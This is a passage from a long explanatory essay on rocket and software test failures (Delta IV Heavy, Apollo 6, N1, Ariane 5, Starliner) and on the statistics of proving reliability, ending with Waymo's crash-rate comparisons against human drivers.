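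Boeing's main remedy was to raise p₀. It fitted a relief valve that opens at a higher pressure and changed the software to increase the tank pressure late in the burn, according to SpaceRef's *Corrective Action Defined for Delta IV Heavy Demo Early Cut-off Anomaly*. The tank was already qualified for the higher pressure. Boeing also changed when the computer would accept a dry reading. It planned to launch the next Delta IV, carrying a weather satellite, without any of these changes, because its analysis showed no possibility of cavitation on that flight.

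Berglund and colleagues report that Boeing now checks every Delta IV mission for cavitation, under both the expected conditions and the worst ones it predicts. This is sensible because the fault depends on the mission, and the pipe's earlier successes came from flights with different accelerations and flow rates. The fault is also a counterexample to Musk's view that one successful flight rules out a design flaw, since this flaw had been present on every earlier successful flight.

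### All stages live from the first flight

Delta IV Heavy used a booster that had already flown alone, but Saturn V had three new or largely new stages. Its engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, led by Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets since the 1930s, wanted to introduce the stages one at a time. They planned to launch a working first stage with dead weight on top, then add a working second stage, and so on.

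George Mueller, who had come from the Air Force's missile programmes, took over NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963. The next month, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, he told the heads of NASA's spaceflight centres to make "all-up" flights as early as possible (Mueller, 1963). The first Saturn V would fly with every stage live and a complete Apollo spacecraft on top. Mueller wanted two successful flights before a crew went aboard, although the official schedule put the first crew on the seventh rocket.

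Von Braun recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea sounded reckless to his team. Experience had taught them never to make more than one major change between test flights. The rule makes sense because engineers who change one thing at a time know where to look when a rocket fails. Some of the team also doubted that the second stage, with its five hydrogen-burning engines, would be ready. One pointed out that nobody knew how to estimate the odds for a stage that had never flown.

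Mueller's best technical argument was that a rocket without its real upper stages would fly differently from the complete one. Liquid hydrogen is about a fourteenth as dense as water, so a tank of water weighing as much as the upper stages would be much smaller. The test rocket would be shorter, air would flow around it differently, and it would bend and vibrate differently. The team could fill full-sized tanks with liquid hydrogen instead, but then it might as well burn the hydrogen and learn from that.

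Mueller's plan would also save time and money. Von Braun's team had expected at least ten flights without a crew and a first Moon landing on about the seventeenth flight. NASA could not pay for that many flights or fit them in before its end-of-decade deadline for the landing. Von Braun agreed to Mueller's plan within about a week, though several senior engineers still had doubts.

The plan skipped steps in flight testing but not in ground testing. Marshall built a stand that could hold down the whole first stage while its five engines fired at their full 7.5 million pounds of thrust. Contractors fired the upper stages at sites in Mississippi and California. Both upper stages used the J-2, a hydrogen engine made by Rocketdyne. Paul Coffman, who managed the engine's development there, says in *Remembering the Giants* that engineers ran it about 1,700 times before they finished qualifying it.

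Marshall also simulated complete flights electronically, including the sudden loss of one second-stage engine. It gave each part a reliability figure and required the product of these figures to stay above 99%. That product can be badly wrong if the parts were tested in conditions that differ from flight in an important way.

At the launch site, the team tested components first and worked up to the whole vehicle. *Apollo 4*, a chapter of a NASA history, reports that the test catalogue listed 456 tests, 24 of which covered combined systems or the complete space vehicle. The rocket flew on 9 November 1967, and NASA planned to take 4,098 measurements during the mission. The flight succeeded, and the third-stage engine restarted in orbit.

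### Apollo 6

The second Saturn V, Apollo 6, took off without a crew on 4 April 1968. Between 110 and 140 seconds into the flight, it shook lengthwise about five times a second. Engineers call this motion pogo, after the pogo stick.

Pogo is a feedback loop between the engines, the pipes that feed them and the rocket's structure. A small change in thrust makes the rocket stretch and shorten slightly. This changes the pressure of the propellant reaching the pumps, which changes the thrust again. Mueller compared the pipe to an organ pipe and the rocket to a tuning fork in testimony to Congress, quoted in the NASA history *Moonport*. If the pipe and the rocket vibrate at nearly the same rate, each can drive the other. A rocket's natural rate of vibration rises as it burns propellant and gets lighter, so it may match the pipe's for only part of the flight.

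NASA knew about this danger. Pogo had been a persistent problem on an earlier rocket, the Titan II. Engineers had analysed Saturn V extensively before its first launch and concluded they could suppress pogo by keeping the natural frequencies of the pipes and the structure apart. Apollo 4 had shaken too, but only at about a tenth of a g.

The payload helps to explain why Apollo 6 was worse. According to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo 4 had carried only "a hunk of junk" to represent the weight of the lunar lander. Apollo 6 carried a test article with a real lander's shape and weight, which changed how the rocket vibrated. Two first-stage engines were also tuned to the same frequency, which NASA had not intended. So Apollo 4 was not quite a full "all-up" test, and substituting a simple weight for the lander mattered for the same reason Mueller had given against dummy stages.

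Even the remedy was hard to test on the ground. Rocketdyne injected helium into the oxygen pipes of a first-stage engine in six firings, and in four of them the oscillations got worse. Marshall also tried helium injection and saw no oscillations. The engineers eventually trapped helium in existing valves just above the engines, where it acted as a shock absorber.

During the shaking, more than three square metres of surface also came off the section that housed the test lander. Engineers concluded that pogo had not directly caused the damage. They thought that air and moisture trapped inside the section's unvented honeycomb panels had heated.

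Engine 2, one of the second stage's five J-2 engines, lost about 3% of its thrust at 319 seconds and stopped at 413 seconds. Engine 3 stopped just over a second later, although nothing was wrong with it. NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968) traces this second shutdown to swapped wires. When engine 2 failed, the command to close its oxygen valve went to engine 3.

NASA could have easily found the swapped wires on the ground by checking the wiring of each valve individually, as it decided to do on later rockets. A test that closed all the valves together would miss such a swap, because every valve would still close.

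Nobody had planned for the loss of two engines, and the guidance program, which allowed for only one failure, at first used half the actual loss of thrust in its calculations. The control system still kept the rocket stable. The second stage burned for almost a minute longer than planned and the third stage for about half a minute longer, which put the spacecraft into a lopsided but usable orbit. Apollo's director, General Samuel Phillips, called the rocket's survival a "major unplanned accomplishment". About three hours after launch, controllers tried and failed to restart the third stage's single J-2 engine.

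### The igniter line

A small torch lights the J-2 engine from the centre of the plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. A narrow line feeds hydrogen to the torch. Rocketdyne had put a bellows, a short section of thin corrugated metal, in the line so that the line could flex as the engine's temperature changed.

The third-stage engine that failed to restart had run for more than 700 seconds in seven ground firings, and nothing in its data suggested poor workmanship, according to Rocketdyne's *J-2 Engine AS-502 (Apollo 6) Flight Report* (1968). The stage later burned up in the atmosphere, so the investigators had to work from the measurements it had sent back.

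At 645 seconds, during the engine's first burn, the area around it began to cool, which suggested a liquid hydrogen leak. At 684 seconds the cooling intensified and combustion chamber pressure began to fall. The sensors then recorded a burst of heat between 696 and 703 seconds, followed by more cold. From then on the engine ran steadily at slightly reduced thrust until it shut down normally.

According to Rocketdyne, a crack in the bellows first leaked less than 0.3 kilograms of hydrogen a second, then spread until the line broke. With no hydrogen coming in to hold it back, hot gas from the combustion chamber flowed backwards through the igniter and burned it out. A running engine can keep going without its igniter, but it can't restart.

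To test this, Rocketdyne fitted another J-2 with equipment to imitate the leak. It ran the engine normally for 65 seconds, then with a small leak for 55 seconds, then with a larger one, and finally let the gas flow backwards for 29 seconds. The igniter burned out, and the engine lost about as much thrust as Rocketdyne had attributed to the same damage in flight. Coffman remembered being delighted to see copper in the flame, a sign that the engine was burning itself. A test at Marshall gave the same result within a day. Flight data from engine 2 on the second stage showed a similar pattern, and NASA concluded that that engine's igniter line had failed too.

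These tests are strong evidence about what happened after the line broke, but they don't show why it broke, because the engineers produced the leak themselves.

Pogo was an obvious suspect, so Rocketdyne put another J-2 on a vibration table and shook it at least as hard as the flight had, first lengthwise and then sideways. This caused no relevant damage. Rocketdyne found no evidence that pogo had broken the line, though it could not rule out minor damage that grew later. The test also left out several conditions of flight, including the low pressure at altitude, which turned out to be important.

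### How a test stand can hide a fault

The flow inside a bellows can make it vibrate even if nothing shakes it from outside. Gerlach, Bass and colleagues (1970), in *Flow-Induced Vibration of Bellows with Internal Cryogenic Fluid Flows*, set out the mechanism in a study for NASA that followed from the Apollo 6 failure. As liquid passes the corrugations, it forms small whirlpools that break away at regular intervals, and each one pushes on the metal. If these pushes set off a resonance, the movement builds up to

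x = CFQ/k,

where F is the force from the whirlpools, k is the stiffness of the bellows and C depends on the pattern of vibration. Q is the amplification at resonance. It is large when little takes energy out of the vibration and small when something damps it. A larger x means more stress in the metal, which cracks after enough cycles.

Liquid hydrogen is at about −253°C, cold enough to liquefy air, which condenses at roughly −190°C. When hydrogen flows through a bare metal line on a test stand, moisture in the surrounding air freezes onto the metal, and the air can condense there too. Frost and liquid air on the corrugations damp the vibration, which lowers Q. The warm air can also heat the hydrogen just inside the wall until it boils, and the vapour breaks up the whirlpools, which lowers F. These effects don't occur in a vacuum, because there is no air around the line.

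If, for example, the coating cut Q to a fifth of its vacuum value, the bellows would move and the metal would strain only a fifth as much on the stand as in flight. Engineers could fire the engine many times on the ground without cracking a line that would fail within minutes in space.

The NASA accounts support some parts of this explanation better than others. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, when engineers tested the bellows in a vacuum, it vibrated furiously and failed as soon as the fuel flow reached its peak. Coffman also reports failures in tests of similar bellows, both with inert fluids and with liquid hydrogen. He is more cautious about what protected the bellows on the ground, saying only that liquid air "probably" could damp the vibration.

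The accounts also disagree about where the liquid air came from. *Chariots for Apollo* says it was sprayed onto the line to cool it, while Coffman connects it to the hydrogen flowing inside. Coffman's version fits better with Gerlach and colleagues, who describe liquid condensing on the outside of a bellows. They also wrote that the first investigation did not determine how much of the protection came from damping and how much from heat. The finding that the bellows failed in a vacuum is well supported, but how much of the protection came from frost, liquid air or boiling is less certain.

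The J-2's test stand added something protective, whereas people usually worry that a ground test leaves out something harsh, such as the airflow around a rocket. Added protection is easier to overlook because the tests go well. More firings on the same stand would have made the engine look more reliable without providing new evidence about how the bellows would behave in a vacuum.

Testing parts beyond their expected conditions, as von Braun's team did, doesn't necessarily help either. A vibration table shakes a part from outside, so a bellows can pass with a large margin and still shake apart when hydrogen flows through it in a vacuum.

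NASA was able to test the J-2 in a vacuum. Engineers had spent about a year and a half running J-2s in a huge low-pressure chamber in Tennessee, mainly to solve a problem with starting the engine. Coffman doesn't explain why those runs failed to expose the weak bellows. One possible explanation is that the runs were too short, since a test of starting can be brief and a crack needs time at full flow to grow.

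Rocketdyne replaced the bellows with solid, welded line on every engine in the field. As with Delta IV, checking for this kind of fault became a routine calculation. NASA's *Flow-Induced Vibration Assessment Requirements for Metal Bellows and Flexhoses* (2020) applies to all corrugated metal bellows and hoses in flight hardware and ground equipment.

### How engineers found the causes

Investigators could not examine the failed part in either case, so they depended on measurements. Apollo 6 had 2,758 working channels of data at the start of its automatic countdown, and Delta IV Heavy carried more than 1,000 sensors. Many recorded things that nobody expected to be interesting. The temperature readings around the J-2, for instance, showed when the leak began and roughly where it was.

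Missing measurements left the explanation for Apollo 6 incomplete. The accelerometers on its J-2 engines could not record slow vibrations like pogo. At 133 seconds, an accelerometer higher up on the third stage recorded a sharp jolt, but the rocket was not sampling the engine's own instruments at that moment. Rocketdyne therefore could not tell directly what the shaking had done to the engine.

Measurements were useful because engineers could compare them with a physical account of how each part worked. For Delta IV Heavy, the investigators drew up a fault tree, a branching list of the possible causes of the early shutdown, and ruled out 49 of its 50 branches. They also ruled out sloshing or a whirlpool in the tank having pulled gas into the pipe. They simulated the flow for the remaining branch, cavitation, adding the internal details of the tank and pipe step by step. The simulation eventually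 matched the flight readings, and the investigators closed the case on 25 March 2005, about three months after launch.

Predicting the fault would have been harder than reproducing it in a simulation after the flight, when the engineers knew where to look. Boeing would first have had to suspect the top of the oxygen pipe and model it in that much detail for this particular mission.

NASA relied heavily on such explanations when it decided what to do after Apollo 6. Mueller had wanted two successful flights before a crew flew on Saturn V. He later admitted that Apollo 6 "will have to be defined as a failure", so the rocket had one success in two attempts. At 50% confidence, that record demonstrates a reliability of 29%. NASA tested its fixes on the ground and put three astronauts on the next Saturn V. They orbited the Moon in December 1968.

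## Tests that were possible and left out: N1, Ariane 5 and Starliner

Engineers could have tested for Delta IV Heavy's fault only if they had already suspected one particular pipe. In the Soviet N1 moon rocket and Europe's Ariane 5 programmes, by contrast, people asked for the relevant test years before the first flight and were overruled. Boeing's Starliner capsule went into orbit in 2019 without a rehearsal that would have taken about a day. All three programmes had reasons for leaving the test out, some of them defensible.

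### The stand that Korolev refused

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart to Saturn V. According to Air & Space, its first stage had 30 engines, 24 in an outer ring and six inside it, because Soviet industry had not mastered very large first-stage engines. The best inside account of the programme is *Rockets and People Volume IV* (Chertok, 2011). Boris Chertok was a deputy to the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and his department built much of the rocket's electronics.

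Korolev's head of testing, Leonid Voskresenskiy, wanted a stand that could fire the complete first stage. He roughly estimated that it would cost 100 million roubles and take at least a year to design and approve, then at least three to four years to build, so no firing could take place before 1968. Korolev refused. In December 1964 he told Chertok that he understood the benefits, but that such a stand was "unrealistic" and that they had no right to raise the matter if they wanted the N1 built at all. A rival designer was competing for the same money, and Korolev feared that the government would cut his funds. Testing the upper stages cost less because engineers could adapt existing stands near Moscow. Anatoly Zak, who writes on the history of Russian spaceflight, confirms that a station there fired the engines of the second, third and fourth stages.

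Chertok reconstructed this conversation from memory decades later, so the wording may not be exact. The N1 first flew in February 1969, so a stand finished on Voskresenskiy's schedule would have been ready in time. That schedule might well have slipped, because the builders were already behind with the launch site. Still, Korolev's objection was about money and politics rather than physics.

Engineers couldn't make up for the missing stand by firing each engine before installing it, because the engines needed an overhaul after a single firing. Instead, the factory fired two engines from each batch of six and, if both passed, sent the other four to the rocket unfired. If one engine in a batch was flawed, this procedure would miss it two times out of three. If each of the rocket's 30 engines were 99% reliable, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

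The N1 had enough spare thrust to keep flying after losing four engines. Chertok's department built an automatic monitor, called KORD, that measured the temperature, pressures and pump speed in each engine. If a reading went out of bounds, KORD shut the engine down, and the control system switched off the opposite one to keep the thrust balanced. But KORD needed a few hundredths of a second to act, and an exploding pump can wreck neighbouring engines faster than that.

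### Four flights, four failures

On the first flight, on 21 February 1969, small explosive charges opened the propellant valves at ignition, and the surge of current that fired them set off electrical oscillations in the long cables. KORD registered these as a runaway pump in engine 12, so that engine and its opposite shut down as the rocket lifted off. Vibration then broke two thin pipes that led to pressure sensors, one after six seconds and the other after 25. Hot gas from one pipe mixed with kerosene from the other, and by 55 seconds the tail was on fire. The fire burned through cable insulation, which let current from the rocket's 1,000-hertz power supply into KORD's sensor lines, and the remaining 28 engines shut down almost together. The rocket came down 52 kilometres away.

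Chertok believes that firing the complete stage with its flight cables and power supply would have exposed much of this. He had an interest in saying so, since KORD was his department's work, but the timing supports him. The false signal came at ignition and the first pipe broke six seconds later, so neither fault depended on high speed or thin air. Engineers had already measured up to 15 volts of interference at 1,000 hertz in the assembly building. They added capacitors, which reduced it to one volt, and Chertok admits they relaxed too early.

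On the second flight, on 3 July 1969, engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before lift-off. The rocket rose about 200 metres, lost all its engines but one, and fell back on the launch site. The engine's designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, blamed a loose piece of metal in the oxygen pump, possibly from a sensor. One of Chertok's colleagues privately suspected the pump itself, because its clearances were so small that the rotor could rub and ignite in the oxygen if it shifted slightly.

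It matters which of them was right, because a test stand can be used to find two kinds of fault. Firing one example of a stage can expose a weakness in the design, such as clearances that are too tight, but it reveals little about whether another engine has a stray piece of metal in it. To catch that, engineers have to fire the very stage that will fly, as NASA's contractors did with Saturn V. A static fire on the pad, like Falcon Heavy's, would also have tested the flight stage, but only with engines that could fire twice.

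On the third flight, on 27 June 1971, all 30 engines worked, which exposed another fault. Their exhausts merged into a single plume that twisted the rocket about its long axis several times harder than its steering nozzles could resist. The rocket began to spin after 14 seconds and was lost within the first minute. This didn't happen on the first flight because two engines were off, which kept the twist weak enough for the controls to handle. A stand with force sensors might have measured some of the twist, but exhaust flows differently near the ground than in open air, so the lack of a stand explains this failure less well than it explains the first.

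By then the military had complained too. In 1969 Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet strategic missile forces, wrote to the responsible minister that his service used up 20 to 60 missiles in flight tests to make a new type reliable. That many test flights were impossible for a moon rocket. Krylov wanted engines and stages that could be fired on the ground and then flown without being taken apart. Chertok agreed, and also argued for a first-stage test stand. The design bureau settled mainly on a list of repairs, including filters ahead of the pumps, better heat protection and a fire-extinguishing system. Kuznetsov began work on reusable engines.

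The new engines were being tested in 1972, when the fourth N1 stood on the pad with the old ones. A deputy minister who knew the engines well advised waiting. Chertok, the acting technical manager, told the minister that the engines were the only thing he was afraid of, but argued for launching anyway. He said that waiting for the new engines would take at least a year and a half, and that refitting this rocket would cost more than flying it. Five more rockets were already being built, and a flight would at least test the new control system and the separation of the stages. He also thought he had no official grounds for a delay unless Kuznetsov or his ministry asked for one, which neither was going to do.

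The rocket flew steadily for about 107 seconds that November, so the new roll-control engines had worked. Then, a few seconds before the first stage was due to finish, there was an explosion in its tail. The engine builders and the rocket's designers disagreed over whether a pump had failed by itself or the planned shutdown of the six inner engines had sent a pressure surge through the pipes. The government suspended the programme in 1974, and no N1 ever flew with the reusable engines.

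The N1's electrical generator, by contrast, was tested thoroughly on the ground. It was driven by a turbine and had to run for 12 minutes in flight. The makers built 39 turbine drives for ground tests alone and ran them for almost 4,000 hours, despite complaints from ministries about missed deadlines. After the first crash, searchers dug the generators out of the steppe, and the generators started up again after minor repairs. So thorough ground testing was possible in the Soviet programme when a manager insisted on it, though a generator is far cheaper to test than a first stage.

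### Ariane 5: a number too large for its store

The first Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An independent board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to a few lines of software and described the chain of events in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, to measure which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. Each had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer. Their design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

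Part of that software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the team could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

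The alignment program calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number no longer fitted in 16 bits.

Programmers can protect a conversion like this, for instance by telling the computer to use the largest value that fits. The developers found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a trajectory.

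The unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense for a random hardware fault. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down, and the breakdowns are independent, both will fail only once in a million flights. But these two units ran the same program on measurements of the same motion. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that didn't exist, and the air tore the rocket apart.

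### Why the real units were missing from the simulation

No test bench can accelerate a guidance unit for long in all three directions as a rocket does, so a fully realistic test of the sealed unit requires a flight. The board accepted this but pointed out that the fault did not depend on such acceleration. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed artificial accelerometer signals into its electronics. The software would then have received Ariane 5's speeds and failed on the bench.

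Lions states that this test would have exposed the fault if the supplier had run it or the customer had required it. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit passed verification without anyone having to test it against that trajectory.

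The second opportunity was a simulator that ran complete flights with much of the real electrical equipment connected. The project originally decided to connect the real guidance units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 it chose a software model instead, for four reasons. The units were supposed to be fully qualified already by their own tests. The simulator's electronics could not generate signals precise enough to judge the accuracy of navigation. Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model. The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made them harder to connect.

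The board called these arguments technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. Three of the four were that the real units would have been awkward or imprecise to use in the simulator, but a test doesn't need much precision to show that a computer has shut down. The board said it was clearly better to test the whole system with some loss of accuracy, since the project could check navigation accuracy by calculation. The first argument was the dangerous one, because the people running the system test relied on the unit's own tests, which had never included Ariane 5's trajectory.

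The board is slightly more cautious about the system simulation, saying that it "could" have detected the failure. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software on a computer with the trajectory recorded in flight and reproduced the whole chain of events. They knew where to look by then, but an ordinary simulated launch along roughly the right path would have triggered the fault.

### Starliner's missing hours

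Boeing launched Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, on its first orbital flight on 20 December 2019, without a crew. Starliner set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket that carried it, but it read the time too early in the countdown, so its clock was wrong by about 11 hours. After separation, the capsule's computer followed the wrong part of its schedule. The capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit, and its thrusters wasted propellant on small corrections. Controllers rescued the capsule, but it had too little propellant left to reach the station.

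The scare led engineers to recheck the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found that the thruster settings were wrong for the moment just before re-entry when the capsule drops its service module, the section that holds most of its engines. The module could have bumped into the capsule and perhaps damaged it. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before Starliner landed safely in New Mexico.

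Boeing had tested the mission in segments. The joint test with the rocket's software stopped when the capsule separated, shortly before the wrong clock would have had a visible effect. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told reporters in February 2020 that the team had thought testing in segments more logical because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. He denied that cost was the reason and acknowledged that continuing the joint test to the missed burn would have revealed the clock error. The thruster error went undetected because Boeing had used an emulator in place of the service module's real propulsion controller, which was in use for an engine test elsewhere. Something very similar happened with Ariane 5's guidance units. After the review, Boeing agreed to run full-length rehearsals with as much flight hardware as possible.

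The trouble on Starliner's first crewed flight was harder to test for. On 6 June 2024, as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station, five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. Four started working again, and the crew docked. Starliner was also leaking helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. NASA brought the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

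While Starliner was still docked, engineers in New Mexico fired a similar thruster in the pattern of pulses it would have made in flight. It lost thrust too. When they took it apart, they found that heat had made a small Teflon seal swell, which can restrict the flow of propellant. Starliner's thrusters sit close together in insulated pods, where they heat one another, and the pods got hotter in flight than Boeing's models had predicted. Testing thrusters one at a time could not show how hot a crowded pod would get. Firing an entire pod in a vacuum chamber is demanding but possible, and after the flight NASA and Boeing planned pod-level tests.

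NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification and poor leadership, at NASA as well as at Boeing. They were still working on the technical root cause. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the inquiries into those failures had often ended without finding the direct cause. Those flights had therefore given NASA and Boeing evidence that their ground tests did not match the conditions in orbit.

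### How good were the reasons?

Korolev decided against the stand because of its cost. This was a serious reason, since a stand is no use to a programme that loses its funding. But he should have weighed that cost against the losses from learning the same things in flight. The explosion of July 1969 wrecked a launch pad, which its builder expected to take at least a year to repair, and the next N1 didn't fly for almost two years. That delay alone was about half the time Voskresenskiy had wanted for building the stand.

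The schedule argument was weakest for Starliner. A 25-hour rehearsal is long by the standards of a software laboratory, but it would have added little delay to a programme that was already years late. Boeing then repeated the flight at its own expense in 2022.

Trust in proven parts is more persuasive, and engineers couldn't build anything without it. Ariane 4's record was evidence that the guidance unit could survive a launch and measure motion accurately, but not that it could handle speeds Ariane 4 never reached during those 40 seconds. Nobody had written down that limit, and Lions recommended that makers of critical equipment always be required to declare such restrictions.

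Judging these decisions by their outcomes is biased, because inquiry boards investigate programmes that skip a test and fail, while hardly anyone writes about those that skip a test and succeed. Mueller's decision to fly Saturn V with all its stages live eliminated several test flights, and it worked. A reviewer in 1964 or 1992 could not have known which shortcut would turn out badly, but could have asked whether the stated reason really ruled out the test.

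### Questions for a reviewer

White and Tilney's procedure already includes checking whether physics allows a test. A reviewer should also ask which condition can't be reproduced and whether the feared fault depends on it. For Ariane 5, the condition was sustained acceleration, but the fault depended only on a number that engineers could have fed in through a connector. With three full-sized boosters, however, the feared loads come from the transonic airflow itself, which is the condition that can't be reproduced.

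A team that rejects a test because of cost or time should be able to estimate the cost and give a completion date. Voskresenskiy had both for his stand, so we can now see that it might have been ready before the first launch. A team that calls a test impossible without ever estimating its cost may only mean that the test is inconvenient. The team should compare the estimate with the losses from a failed flight, including the pad and months of time.

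A reviewer also needs to know what replaces the missing equipment, and who has compared the substitute with the real thing under this mission's conditions. The people in charge of Ariane 5's simulator would have had to answer that they were relying on the unit's own tests. The reviewer would then check the records of those tests for the Ariane 5 trajectory.

It also helps to imagine that the flight has failed and ask which test investigators would run first. After the Ariane 5 failure, investigators ran the guidance software along the flight path, and during Starliner's crewed mission, engineers fired a thruster in the pattern used in flight. They knew what to test because the problems had already occurred, so a reviewer can't expect to guess every such test in advance. But if the team can name one now and could set it up within weeks of an accident, they can probably run that test before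 launch.

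## Driverless cars: using road miles as the evidence

A single well-chosen test would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5, but most of the faults left in a driverless car after years of development are rare, and developers must run the car for a very long time to measure how rare. They have done this on public roads, counting crashes. No other learned system has such a long and well-measured record of validation in real use.

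### Why testing runs out of time

The statistical problem is older than driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts with a requirement typical of aviation, that a critical system have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

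That requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft carried it for 30 years, the chance of at least one failure would still be about one in ten, and an aircraft has many such systems.

Even if testers fix the faults they find, the wait is still far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated it using data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. One program gave a wrong answer on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug shows up less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years by itself. For the other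 programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

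Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a perfect record proves. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 perfect hours, then, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who expects much better odds needs other evidence. A mechanical engineer can get some by overloading a part, but this rarely works for software, because a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output.

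Human drivers set a much lower safety standard than aviation does. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, that is about one death every three million hours, roughly 300 times aviation's standard of one in a billion hours. A large fleet can drive that many hours, but in practice it has to do so on public roads.

### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of some kind happen at a constant rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−λT). A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would have produced that record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

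λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

If driverless cars travel T miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the event rate is no higher than about 3/T per mile. This is the formula for Falcon Heavy's successful launches, adapted to distance, which is continuous.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Dividing 3 by the number of deaths per mile with human drivers gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need over 12 years to drive that far. This would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

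Measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The relative uncertainty in a count of n random events is roughly 1.96/√n at 95% confidence, so measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

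Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about four million injury-free miles. The early record of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, shows how quickly such evidence can build up. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported no injuries in the first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the rule of three, that put the injury-crash rate below about three per million miles, an upper limit slightly above the human benchmark of 2.80 that Waymo's researchers later used.

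In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. That is about three crashes, compared with the 20 expected at the human benchmark rate. If Waymo's cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a result that good would have been about three in a million.

### Waymo's record in 2026

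By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages it publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits, calculated as if the human crash rate were known perfectly.

| Crash outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
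|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These comparisons use a method that Waymo's researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. The method includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Counting each human crash only once would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

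The injury crash rate for human drivers includes an upward correction because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

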